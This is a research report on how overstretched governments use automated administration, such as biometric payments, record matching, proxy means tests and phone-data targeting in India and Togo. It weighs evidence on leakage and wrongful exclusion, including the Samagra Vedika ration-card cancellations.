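# How low-capacity states adopt automated administration and what that predicts for advanced AI

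## State capacity and automated administration

Automated administration is the use of software to make, or effectively determine, a decision about a person's benefit, charge or penalty. Governments short of staff, records and money have come to rely on it. Ration shops check fingerprints before handing over grain, welfare departments link databases to find undeclared cars, and pension offices let a program grant or refuse a claim before an official opens the file. The same governments can now buy advanced AI: language models, which read and write ordinary text, and agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks. Past automation by overstretched governments can be used as a reference class, a set of similar cases, for predicting how they will use advanced AI. Forecasters start from how often such cases turned out well or badly, then adjust for what is different this time. The quality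 of the forecast depends on which cases are included, and choosing them requires a definition of an overstretched government.

### State capacity and capacity pressure

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which requires staff, records, money and control over its officials. Political scientists have defined the term in many ways. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman reduced it to three abilities: raising revenue, keeping order by force where necessary, and administering the country, which requires competent officials, record keeping and reach across the territory. They left out results such as literacy and infant mortality because a government with poor schools may be able to run good ones but choose not to.

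That leaves only indirect evidence. Hanson and Sigman gathered 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015, among them tax revenue as a share of the economy, police officers per thousand people, the frequency of censuses and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. Some are less obvious. A state that collects most of its tax on imports probably has less capacity than one that taxes incomes, since a few customs posts can handle imports while an income tax needs records on much of the population. The model treats capacity as a quantity that nobody observes, and each indicator as a noisy reading of it:

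indicator = constant + weight × capacity + error

A statistical routine then estimates the weights and every country's yearly score together. Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate capacities, but those versions never settled on stable answers, and they concluded that the three abilities are hard to pull apart in practice. (A model that fails to settle is weaker evidence than one that settles on a single factor, but it does suggest that the national data cannot support anything finer.)

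A national score is useful for comparing countries over decades, but less useful for studying automation, because software usually goes to a particular agency to handle a particular workload. In Brazil, for example, no single score would describe both the federal audit court and the national social security institute, INSS. The audit court scored 89 out of 100 for oversight in the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023*, where 61 counts as adequate, and the OECD scored the country 0.79 on its 2025 index of digital government, against a member average of 0.70. But *Fila de espera do INSS cai para 1,2 milhão de requerimentos* (Máximo, 2026) reports that INSS began 2026 with 3.07 million undecided requests and still had 1.28 million in late August.

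Researchers have measured the capacity of Brazil's federal agencies individually. *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (Bersch, Praca and Taylor 2017) uses data on more than 326,000 civil servants. The project's slides, Taylor's *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, list the components of the capacity score for the 95 most significant federal agencies: the share of staff in core or expert careers, average length of service, average salary, and the number of staff borrowed from elsewhere. The differences between agencies are large. According to *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a research summary from Stanford University's CDDRL, some Brazilian agencies are professional and others incompetent, while the bureaucracy as a whole is in the middle of the world range.

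Even an agency score of this kind omits workload. An office of well-paid experts with long careers can still receive twice as many claims as it can read. This report uses "capacity pressure" to mean a workload larger than an agency's staff and records can handle, whether the country is poor, middling or rich. *The Political Economy of Bureaucratic Overload* (Dasgupta and Kapur 2020) documents it among rural development officials across India, using a survey and work-time diaries. Officials with fewer resources for their duties implemented programmes worse, plausibly because they had too little time to manage them. Officials also got fewer resources in places where it was less clear which politician was responsible for the results. Capacity pressure is therefore partly a political choice, and a government that installs software to relieve it may have been able to hire more staff instead.

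### Four techniques

Most of this automation rests on four techniques that predate language models and are much narrower. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can read a letter it has never seen, answer questions about it and draft a reply.

Biometric authentication checks a fingerprint, iris or face against a stored record before a person receives a service. An operator first enrols the person by storing a template. At each later visit, a scanner takes a new image, and the person passes if software scores its similarity to the template above a set threshold. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, explain that this appeals to poorer countries because passwords and PINs are unrealistic where many people cannot read. They cite a count of at least 230 programmes in more than 80 countries. The check establishes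 only that the person at the counter is the person on file, not whether they qualify for the service. It also cannot take account of an explanation from a labourer whose worn fingertips fail to match. A language model could process that explanation, but it could not confirm by itself who was speaking.

Record matching joins government databases to determine which entries belong to the same person and what that person owns. The simplest version links two entries only if the name or number is identical in both, so it can miss a match when one clerk writes "Murali" and another writes "Muralee". Amnesty International described the more elaborate version behind Samagra Vedika, the welfare system of the Indian state of Telangana. The software first cleans the entries and sorts them into groups of plausible matches, because comparing every possible pair would be too slow (a million entries make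 about 500 billion pairs). It then scores each pair within a group for similarity of name, address and date of birth, and classifies the pair as a match or not. Finally, it clusters the matching pairs into one profile per person. A wrong match can attribute a stranger's car to a widow on a pension, which may disqualify her. Amnesty International could not complete its audit because it lacked access to the vendor's software, so nobody outside knows how often this happens. Like a language model, the scored version of matching can use machine learning, but it produces only a likelihood that two entries are one person.

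The proxy means test is a statistical estimate of a household's income or consumption from visible traits. Governments use it where they cannot check what people earn, as in the Philippines, where the informal sector made up nearly half of all employment in 2006. Velarde (2018), in *The Philippines’ Targeting System for the Poor*, lists the 17 indicators in that country's first version, including the material of the roof and walls, the type of toilet, ownership of a refrigerator, family size and schooling. Statisticians set the weight for each answer by regression on a household survey, and the weighted sum gives a predicted income per head. The household counts as poor if that prediction falls below the poverty line for its province. Unlike a language model, the formula fits on a page or two and always gives families with the same answers the same score. But it cannot account for anything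 outside its 17 indicators, such as a breadwinner's stroke last month.

In a rule-based automatic decision, programmers turn a law's conditions into code that checks them against the data on file. A rule might grant a pension to anyone over 65 with fifteen years of recorded contributions. Someone with fourteen years in the database and a fifteenth recorded only in a bankrupt employer's ledger would be refused, even though the code worked as written. A lawyer can read such a rule and challenge it line by line. A language model could read a photograph of the ledger, but its conclusion might change with the wording of the request, and its reasons are harder to inspect. Amnesty International distinguishes fully automated systems, which involve no human, from semi-automated ones, in which software advises or picks out cases for review. The difference can be slight in an office under pressure,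 where an official who signs several hundred of the program's refusals a day is not really reviewing them.

### Counting the errors

All of these techniques can fail in two directions, and money can go astray as well. The three measures are:

- exclusion error = eligible people left out ÷ all eligible people
- inclusion error = ineligible people let in ÷ all ineligible people
- leakage = money that does not reach the people entitled to it ÷ all money paid out

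Where the decision concerns a tax or a fine, the counterpart of leaving someone out is overcharging a person who met the rules.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, 400 are eligible for a grant. A proxy means test ranks the households by predicted income, and the ministry pays those below a cut-off it chooses.

| Setting | Eligible households paid | Ineligible households paid | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
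|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 220 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 45% | 5% |
| Middle cut-off | 300 of 400 | 100 of 600 | 25% | 17% |
| High cut-off | 360 of 400 | 220 of 600 | 10% | 37% |
| Middle cut-off, better data | 350 of 400 | 50 of 600 | 12.5% | 8% |

In the first three rows the ministry changes only the cut-off, and reducing one error increases the other. Predicted incomes are imperfect, so eligible and ineligible households overlap in the ranking, and any cut-off within the overlap misclassifies some of them. The high cut-off also costs more because the ministry pays 580 grants instead of 400. Both errors fall only in the last row, where the ministry has, for example, bought a more recent survey or corrected its registers, so the two groups overlap less.

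Published figures are not always comparable because studies use different denominators. Velarde divides the number of ineligible households admitted by the number of households the test selects, rather than by the number of all ineligible households. This gives the middle cut-off an inclusion error of 100 in 400, or 25 percent, compared with 17 percent in the table. Velarde's measure is useful because it equals leakage when every grant is the same size and nobody steals. If officials also steal a tenth of what the 300 eligible households should get, leakage rises to 130 grants' worth in 400, or 32.5 percent, and changing the cut-off will not recover the stolen money.

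How to balance exclusion error against inclusion error is a political decision. Velarde recounts that the Philippine government chose to keep exclusion error down and accept more inclusion error. It reasoned that neighbours could fairly easily point out a better-off family on the list in a public check, whereas poor families wrongly left off would seldom have the standing to contest the result. A finance ministry with a fixed budget might well have chosen the reverse.

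### Officials as the standard of comparison

Software that selects families for benefits should be compared with the officials it replaces, as they actually work, with their backlogs and temptations. Software that leaves out 25 percent of eligible families may be seriously flawed, but it is an improvement if the village officials who used to draw up the list left out 40 percent and let in more of their own friends.

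Biometric payments in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, performed poorly compared with a perfect system but were a large improvement on the one they replaced. In a 2016 study, Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts began paying public-works wages and pensions through biometric smartcards. The subdistricts still waiting showed how the old system performed over the same period. In the public-works programme, where officials had been claiming wages for work nobody did, leakage was 12.7 percentage points lower in the subdistricts with smartcards, a fall of 41 percent. These figures imply that the old system lost about 31 percent of the money and the new one still lost about 18 percent.

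Measuring leakage alone can mislead, however. The same three economists later studied stricter biometric requirements in Jharkhand, which ranks low among Indian states for capacity. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2025) reports that corruption fell there too, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Any comparison has to count both leakage and wrongful exclusion, before and after a reform.

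Comparing an automated system's errors with those of the office it replaced is often hard. A clerk who waves a claimant away from the counter leaves no record, so the old office's errors tend to be undercounted. Equal error rates can also cause unequal harm. A person whom one official turns away may return another day and find a more helpful one, while a wrong database entry produces the same refusal at every visit, and for everyone whose entry has the same fault. The right baseline is also disputed. If a government understaffed an office for years and then automated it, the office as it stood is the right comparison for judging the software, but a properly staffed office may be a better one for judging the government.

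### Three views

There are three competing views of automated administration in low-capacity states. The first is that automation replaces missing capacity. Software reliably does work that officials are too few or too dishonest to do, so weak governments have the most to gain. The second is that automation saves money by excluding people with valid claims. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had this in mind when he described welfare systems as using technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish", as quoted by Amnesty International. The third is that automation depends on existing capacity, because software needs accurate records, competent staff and a working appeals process, and the governments most tempted to automate are the least likely to have them.

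They disagree largely about facts: whether agencies automate to reduce backlogs or to cut costs, whether the software leaves out fewer eligible people than officials did, and whether anyone in authority learns of the failures and fixes them. They disagree most sharply about whether software can substitute for state capacity or depends on it. If it can substitute, the most overstretched agencies should benefit most from advanced AI, but if it depends on capacity, those agencies may adopt it just as eagerly and get the worst results.

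## The view that automation replaces missing capacity

A government that wants to stop theft from its welfare payments needs someone in every village to check who gets the money, and a low-capacity state cannot hire or supervise that many people. According to the World Bank's *Phone Monitoring to Improve Service Delivery* (2019), governments in low-income countries often struggle to monitor programmes affordably, especially across thousands of communities and in very remote areas. Supporters of automation argue that software can do much of this checking at a price these states can afford. The same reasoning applies to taxes, where a computer can compare far more records than inspectors can.

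Muralidharan and colleagues also argue that politicians tend to neglect state capacity because they expect the benefits to arrive after they have left office, but that better payment technology can produce results within two years. A former Indian finance minister had even higher hopes, predicting that Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity number, would be "a game changer for governance".

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

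The public-works programme in Andhra Pradesh was easy to steal from. It guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and local officials called field assistants recorded who turned up. Wages went into post office accounts, but many workers, especially those who could not read, gave their passbooks to the field assistants, who withdrew the cash and handed it out in the village. In an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, a worker earns 100 rupees, and the field assistant reports 150, pays the worker 90 and keeps 60. When field assistants claimed wages for work nobody had done, the person whose name they used might never find out.

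The smartcard reform changed both how workers proved their identity and who paid them. The state hired banks, whose contractors recruited women living in the villages to hand out the cash. A worker inserted a card into a reader, which randomly selected one of ten fingers to scan. If the print matched the one on the card, the woman paid the wage and printed a receipt. Field assistants could no longer collect a cardholder's wages by holding the passbook.

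The state started the project in 2006, but by late 2009 the banks in 8 of its 23 districts had made very little progress. It reassigned those districts, which had about 19 million rural residents, to banks that had already introduced smartcards elsewhere. Because the rollout there was starting again, the researchers could randomise its order. A lottery put 112 subdistricts first, 139 in the middle and 45 last. The middle group gave the researchers time to finish their surveys before the last group switched, more than two years after the first. They surveyed households in 880 villages in 2010 and again in 2012, when they obtained data on 8,114 households, and compared what people reported receiving with what the government recorded paying.

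By mid-2012, only about half the payments in the first group went to people with smartcards. The researchers still compared all of the first group, including villages that smartcards had not reached, with all of the last group. Their results therefore describe the reform as the government managed to carry it out.

Workers in the waiting subdistricts collected their wages an average of 34 days after finishing the work, although the legal limit was 14. The reform shortened the wait by 5.8 to 10 days, depending on the statistical specification, and made it more predictable. It also cut 22 minutes from the time needed to collect a payment, which had been almost two hours including travel and queues.

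Households in the smartcard subdistricts also earned 24 percent more from the programme, while official spending did not detectably change. This is the main evidence that officials were stealing less. The 41 percent fall in leakage is less certain. Households held an average of 1.9 job cards, so the official payments on each card had to be scaled up before they could be compared with a household's earnings, which made the estimate noisier. If smartcards had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 11 percent of the time. A simpler measure also suggests that leakage fell. In the waiting subdistricts, 26 percent of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing, and the reform cut that share by 8.4 percentage points. Pension leakage was already much lower, and it fell by 2.8 points, or 47 percent.

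As theft fell, the share of households doing public work rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42 percent. Officials apparently gave real jobs to people in whose names they had previously claimed wages. Participation could have fallen instead, since officials who cannot steal from a programme may lose interest in running it. Field assistants could still make money from the programme, which may be why they kept organising work.

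Among people who had used a smartcard or enrolled for one, 90 percent of workers and 93 percent of pensioners preferred the new system, and only 3 percent preferred the old one, even though 60 percent of the workers feared that the reader would fail when they came to collect their pay. The works-programme reform cost about $4 million a year in the eight districts. The researchers valued the time it saved workers at $4.5 million and the reduction in leakage at $38.5 million, though the reduction in leakage moved money from officials to workers and did not save the government money.

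The government had bought extra staff as well as extra checks, and software was responsible for only part of the improvement. In villages that had switched to the new system, payments became faster for people with and without cards, which suggests that the banks and the local women made the difference. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that fingerprints reduced the fraud. The lottery did not decide who got a card within a village, so comparisons between people with and without cards are less reliable than the overall results.

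The reform also kept a manual override. A village switched once 40 percent of its recipients had enrolled, and recipients who had not enrolled continued to receive cash against a paper list. People with cards could be paid even if their fingerprints failed to match. The researchers first considered the override a loophole, and it probably allowed fraud to continue. About 11 percent of the households on the programme's books did not exist or had moved away, and the reform had no clear effect on that figure. The researchers later concluded that the override had protected legitimate recipients and was probably worth the fraud. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, also credit the gradual roll-out, which gave officials three to five years to find and correct problems.

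### Phone calls in Telangana

Technology can also help a government supervise its officials while leaving the decisions to them. The Indian state of Telangana paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers to help them buy seeds and fertiliser. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which officials in randomly selected areas learned that callers would phone farmers to ask how well the programme was working.

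The calls reduced the number of farmers who did not get their money by 7.8 percent. This is a modest gain. If 15 in every 100 farmers would otherwise have gone without, the calls would have helped about one of them. But the calls were very cheap, at 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered, while the smartcards cost about 10 cents for each dollar of leakage they prevented in the works programme. The calls were also less risky for farmers, because a failed fingerprint check can stop a payment but a failed call does not.

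### Phone records in Togo

Andhra Pradesh and Telangana knew whom they were supposed to pay, but Togo, in West Africa, had no register of poor households when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. *Scaling up Social Assistance Where Data is Scarce*, a World Bank paper, reports that a lack of databases severely limited some governments' response to the pandemic. Togo, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo tried to get around the problem with machine learning and new kinds of data, such as phone records.

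Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. People applied by dialling in from a mobile phone, and the government looked up their home and occupation in the voter register. Informal workers around the capital, Lomé, received about $10 every two weeks through their phones. This first phase reached roughly 510,000 people. The government then wanted to extend Novissi to the rural poor, but it could not identify them from the voter register, and the last census, from 2011, had no information on wealth.

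Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, developed a two-step method for choosing aid recipients. They first used satellite-based wealth estimates to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, estimated how poor each one was, and trained a model to predict this from phone records. The model used hundreds of features, including where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile data. The government paid the subscribers whom the model scored as poorest. The budget covered 29 percent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

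The researchers compared this method with other ways of selecting the same share of people. The table gives each method's exclusion error, counting the poorest 29 percent as eligible.

| Method | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
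| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Ten-question poverty score | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, phone records did better than every other method the government could have used, but they missed more than half of the poorest people. Novissi's original rule would have done worse than a lottery, because the government had designed it for people the lockdown had put out of work, who were not necessarily the poorest. In the national simulation, simply paying agricultural workers would have been slightly more accurate than using phone records. The proxy means test was much more accurate, although the simulation overstated its accuracy by using a freshly calibrated formula. Togo could not have used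 one in 2020, because that would have required a national register of households.

The rural figures need some caution. The researchers could not measure consumption in a phone survey, so they used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor, and that formula explained only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally. The 53 percent therefore measures how often one estimate disagreed with another. Precision also fell by 10 to 14 percent when the model or phone records were about 18 months out of date, which nearly eliminated the advantage over choosing recipients by where they lived.

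Many poor people never received a score. Aiken and colleagues found that, among phone subscribers, the model was no more likely to miss women than men. But only 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

A follow-up study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), used data from Bangladesh and Togo to examine when phone records are worth using despite their lower accuracy. Proxy means tests were again the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective when a programme had little money relative to the number of households it had to screen, because an expensive survey would use up too much of the budget. The study estimates that phone-based selection would be the best choice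 for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes, which leaves most programmes better off with older methods.

### Conditions for biometric checks

Muralidharan and colleagues, who ran the smartcard trial, do not recommend fingerprint checks everywhere. A check can stop someone from collecting a benefit in another person's name, but it cannot stop a ration dealer from taking a customer's fingerprint and handing over too little grain. They cite India's cooking-gas subsidy as a case that suited identity checks, because people were using fake accounts to divert subsidised gas to businesses. Prabhat Barnwal found that household gas purchases fell by 11 to 14 percent when the government tied the subsidy to Aadhaar, then recovered when it withdrew the rule. The fall came mostly from the largest buyers, which suggests that the rule mainly blocked fraudulent purchases, although Barnwal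 had no household survey data to rule out some wrongful refusals.

Where a government does use biometric checks, they make five suggestions:

1. Provide fallbacks for people whose check fails, including ones that work offline. Someone who always uses the same ration shop might need an online check only once a year. Before deleting a ration card, officials should visit the household and also confirm that nobody has used the card for at least 12 months.
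2. Use the technology to improve the service before trying to save money. For example, it could let people collect rations anywhere in India, or choose cash instead of grain.
3. Measure recipients' experiences continuously so that officials can find and fix exclusion quickly. A call centre could make thousands of short calls a day, as an extension of the Telangana approach.
4. Add questions about Aadhaar to representative household surveys.
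5. Build trust between the government and its critics. Officials should admit that some of a fall in spending may come from wrongful refusals, and critics should recognise that leakage also costs poor people money.

Small error rates matter at this scale. If 2 percent of Indians lose a benefit, that is more than 20 million people. But the suggestions also require people to approve the overrides, visit the households, make the calls and act on the answers, which limits how much capacity software can replace.

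### Whether ordinary roll-outs would do as well

All three programmes had close involvement from researchers and strong support from senior officials, so other governments may get worse results from the same technology. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, a summary of the Andhra Pradesh trial, warns that others "may struggle to follow its lead", because the state had more administrative capacity than many of its peers and put a great deal of political effort into the project. One index ranked Andhra Pradesh third of 19 Indian states for governance.

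Even there, the first attempt stalled in about a third of the districts. The trial measured a second attempt in those districts, after the state had solved the main problems elsewhere, and coverage still ranged from 31 percent in one district to nearly 100 percent in another. Political leaders nearly scrapped the project in 2013 because they kept hearing complaints passed on by local officials who had lost income from it, and heard much less from satisfied recipients. The trial's results helped persuade them to continue, but most reforms don't have that kind of evidence.

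The objection has limits. The government ran the smartcard programme itself, at full scale, so the results already reflect official administration rather than a small charity pilot. Muralidharan and colleagues also point out that governments with slower and leakier payments have more to gain, and they consider it unclear whether returns elsewhere would be higher or lower.

The results were less favourable in their later trial in Jharkhand, where many legitimate recipients lost access to food rations. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to political priorities, because Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service, while Jharkhand set out to save money. If they are right, the hardest part of the smartcard programme to copy may be the government's willingness to keep paying people whose fingerprints did not match, and to accept some fraud as a result. A government that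 automates to cut spending has little reason to keep making those payments.

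## The view that automation excludes valid claimants to save money

Critics of automated welfare argue that governments often adopt it to cut spending and end up turning away people who are entitled to help. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera have made part of this case against fingerprint checks in Indian ration shops, and Human Rights Watch has criticised a poverty score in Jordan on similar grounds.

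In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston made this case for the world as a whole, telling the UN General Assembly in 2019 that a "digital welfare state" already existed or was emerging in many countries. A UN press release reproduced by Statewatch (2019) reports his view that the motives were all too often to "slash welfare spending", watch people and make profits for companies. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of public services and the risks to human rights*, Alston drew on visits to the United Kingdom and the United States and on 60 submissions from 34 countries. This evidence is broad, but people who write to a UN rapporteur about welfare technology are likely to have complaints, and neither country he visited is a low-capacity state.

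On this view, a government counts every deleted name as money saved, even if the person was entitled to benefits. People who were wrongly removed then have to prove the mistake to officials who tend to believe the software. Amnesty International adds that austerity and political claims about rampant fraud push agencies to buy such systems. Its main Indian example is Samagra Vedika, Telangana's record-matching system.

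### How Samagra Vedika refuses a claim

A private company, Posidex Technologies, built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who used it to profile people of interest. Telangana tested it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. This history comes from the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera that relied on interviews and bidding records because the state refused to release the code.

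A food security card, usually called a ration card, lets a poor household buy subsidised grain. In Telangana the household's income must be below 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside (about $1,800) or 200,000 in a city. Nobody in the household may own a car, run a business such as a shop or hold a regular job. Officials used to check all this through documents and home visits. With Samagra Vedika, a decision goes through these steps:

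1. The software searches as many as 30 government databases, which cover vehicles, land, houses, pensions, and electricity and water connections, among other things. The state had more than 380 million individual records for developing the system, or about a dozen for each resident.
2. It matches records to the claimant's family by name, address and whatever other details a database includes, such as a birth date or a father's name, and accepts any pair that scores above a threshold.
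3. It applies the eligibility rules to the combined profile. One matching car registration is enough to mark the household as ineligible.
4. An official consults the result and decides. The official may overrule the software, but only by giving reasons and evidence.
5. If the official cancels or refuses the card, the household has to prove that it qualifies.

The fourth step formally leaves the decision to a person. But officials with a backlog have a strong reason to agree with the software, because agreeing lets them move on to the next file, while disagreeing requires them to collect evidence and write an explanation.

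Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, was refused because software wrongly matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Matching software has to allow for missing middle names because clerks often leave them out, so it can treat two men with the same first and last name as one person. A birth date or a father's name might distinguish them, but only some of the databases include those details.

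Officials had cancelled the family's card in 2016. They did not decide on Bee's application to renew it until 2021, when they refused it because of the car. With help from a charity, she traced the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials then accepted that the software had made a mistake, but refused her again, saying her family earned too much. The Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue. The car explains the 2021 refusal but may not explain the original cancellation, since the state was only piloting the software in 2016.

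Another Hyderabad resident, Maher Bee, had her claim refused because her family was wrongly recorded as owning a car. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. The family now pays 10 rupees a kilogram for rice instead of three. They buy it from dealers who divert it from the ration system, so the refusal added to demand for diverted rice, even though automation is supposed to prevent such theft.

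### The Supreme Court order and the re-check

S. Q. Masood, an activist at the charity that helped Bismillah Bee, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed the case because the COVID-19 lockdown was ending. Masood appealed, and two judges of the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), ordered Telangana to check in the field every card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. They also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain under oath what field checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. Chowdhury (2022), in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, quotes the court reminding the state that the case was "not a luxury litigation", because it concerned people who depended on rations.

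The order dealt with the missing checks and hearings. It did not mention Samagra Vedika, assess its accuracy or forbid the state from using it.

The court put the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million. Other counts range from the Pulitzer Center's 1.86 million for 2014 to 2019 to nearly 2.2 million in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary*. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all the cancellations, because the Pulitzer Center's count begins two years before the state adopted the system. According to The News Minute, Masood's lawyer also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers.

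By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for a re-check and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of the processed applications, or 7.5 percent. Another 286,165 households were still waiting.

The data don't fully support the Pulitzer Center's conclusion that at least 7.5 percent of the cancelled cards were wrongly cancelled. Families with valid claims were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all 1.9 million could be lower. It could also be higher if many eligible families had moved away, had never heard of the re-check or had run into the same database error again. Some families may have become eligible only after the cancellation, for example by selling a car. The firm finding is that more than 15,000 households qualified when someone checked. The total would be about 37,000 if the approval rate were the same for the pending applications, and about 143,000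 if it were the same for every cancelled card.

The government has said that it attaches a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases and has corrected most of these errors. The re-check does not disprove this, because the two percentages have different denominators. But even an error rate of 5 percent, applied to 1.9 million cancellations, would still mean 95,000 households.

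### False matches in a large population

Even a false-match rate far below 5 percent can harm many people in a state as large as Telangana. Reddy (2026), in *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*, reports that the state planned to distribute 10.5 million cards in August 2026. Suppose software checks 10 million households against the vehicle register, finds 95 percent of the car owners, and wrongly links a car to 0.5 percent of the households without one.

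| Car owners on the list | Owners flagged | Families without a car flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 47,500 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 49,750 | 51% |

With 500,000 car owners on the list, the state could truthfully announce that it had removed 475,000 ineligible households, but it would also have cut off 47,500 families who had no car. A state that repeats a successful purge should trust each new flag less. The second row shows a list from which the state has already removed most car owners. The software is as accurate as before, but more than half of its flags are now wrong because so few owners are left to find.

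Searching more databases raises the risk of a false match. If ten registers each had a false-match rate of 0.5 percent, and their errors were independent, a household that met every rule would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Among 9.5 million such households, that is about 465,000. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a common name can produce false matches in every register. Fewer households would then be affected, but some would have to prove that they didn't own a car, didn't own a house and didn't hold a government job.

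The threshold controls how many of these errors the software makes. Amnesty International explains that engineers often choose one by putting a price on each kind of error and minimising the total:

total cost = price of a missed match × missed matches + price of a false match × false matches

The state pays a benefit it did not owe when the system misses a claimant's car. If the system wrongly matches a family to a car, the family loses its food, but the state saves the price of the grain. If the state counts only its own budget, the cheapest threshold is one that treats every claimant as a car owner and refuses them all. To set a reasonable threshold, somebody has to decide how much a wrongly refused family matters.

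Home visits would catch many of the mistakes at a manageable cost. In the first row of the table, inspectors would have to visit 522,500 flagged households instead of 10 million, so the software would save most of the inspection work without deciding any case. India's Department of Food and Public Distribution has told Parliament that the state of Punjab follows a similar procedure, deleting flagged names only after field verification. But nobody can easily tell how often electronic checks go wrong nationwide. The department also told Parliament that it had no data on how many ration cards states had cancelled through their electronic identity checks.

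### The same software for new cards

In January 2024, Telangana invited applications for new ration cards. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state would check the applications with Samagra Vedika, even though a different party had taken office since the mass cancellations and the Supreme Court was still hearing Masood's case.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, told South First that the software now filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. This claim concerns inclusion error, and software that catches 95 percent of spurious applications could still refuse many genuine ones. Ranjan also said that state officials personally verified the cases of genuine applicants they had overlooked, and that Al Jazeera had found only "a single case" of wrongful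 exclusion, although the state's own re-check had by then approved 15,471 applications.

Later figures do not show whether the software still makes the same mistakes. Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*, reports that the state received more than 2.8 million applications between January and mid-July 2025, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391. Only 4 percent of these decisions were rejections, but most applications were still undecided, and the totals do not show how many rejections came from a database match.

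The delay harmed people whom the state had already refused by mistake. In November 2023 the High Court found Maher Bee eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued them. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG*, households also need a ration card for public health insurance, housing programmes and a loan waiver, so one false match can deprive a family of these as well as rice.

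### Living pensioners listed as dead in Haryana

Haryana, in northern India, has a similar system called Family ID, or Parivar Pehchan Patra. It links government databases to build a profile of every family and uses algorithms to check who qualifies for welfare. Family ID listed a man named Dhuli Chand as dead, and the state stopped his pension. In September 2022, Chand, who was 103, dressed as a bridegroom and rode a chariot through Rohtak with a band to convince officials that he was alive.

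The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that Haryana had declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, thousands of them wrongly. Most of the entries were probably correct, since a state of more than 25 million people would normally have at least that many deaths in three years. But even 3,000 mistakes would be 1 percent of the total, and each could leave an old person without an income. The state's database also listed some poor people as well-off and some disabled people as able-bodied, and they lost other benefits as a result.

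Being wrongly recorded as dead should be the easiest of these errors to correct, because the claimant can appear in person. Chand still needed a parade to get it corrected, which is strong evidence for the critics' claim about the burden of proof. This is only one case, but the journalists report that others also faced red tape when they asked officials to correct their records.

### The government's reply

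Telangana defends Samagra Vedika against critics by arguing that checks by officials were worse. Ranjan told the Pulitzer Center that in-person checks depended on "the discretion of officials" and led to corruption. He also said several departments had tested the system on samples and found it very accurate, but the state has not published data that would let outsiders confirm this.

There is good evidence that the officials did their work badly. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examined Telangana's welfare pensions from April 2018 to March 2021, when local officials still verified applications by hand. In a sample of 960 cases, they approved 312 without a verification report and 202 without an application. In 38 cases, officials used their own fingerprints to draw the pensions of people who had died.

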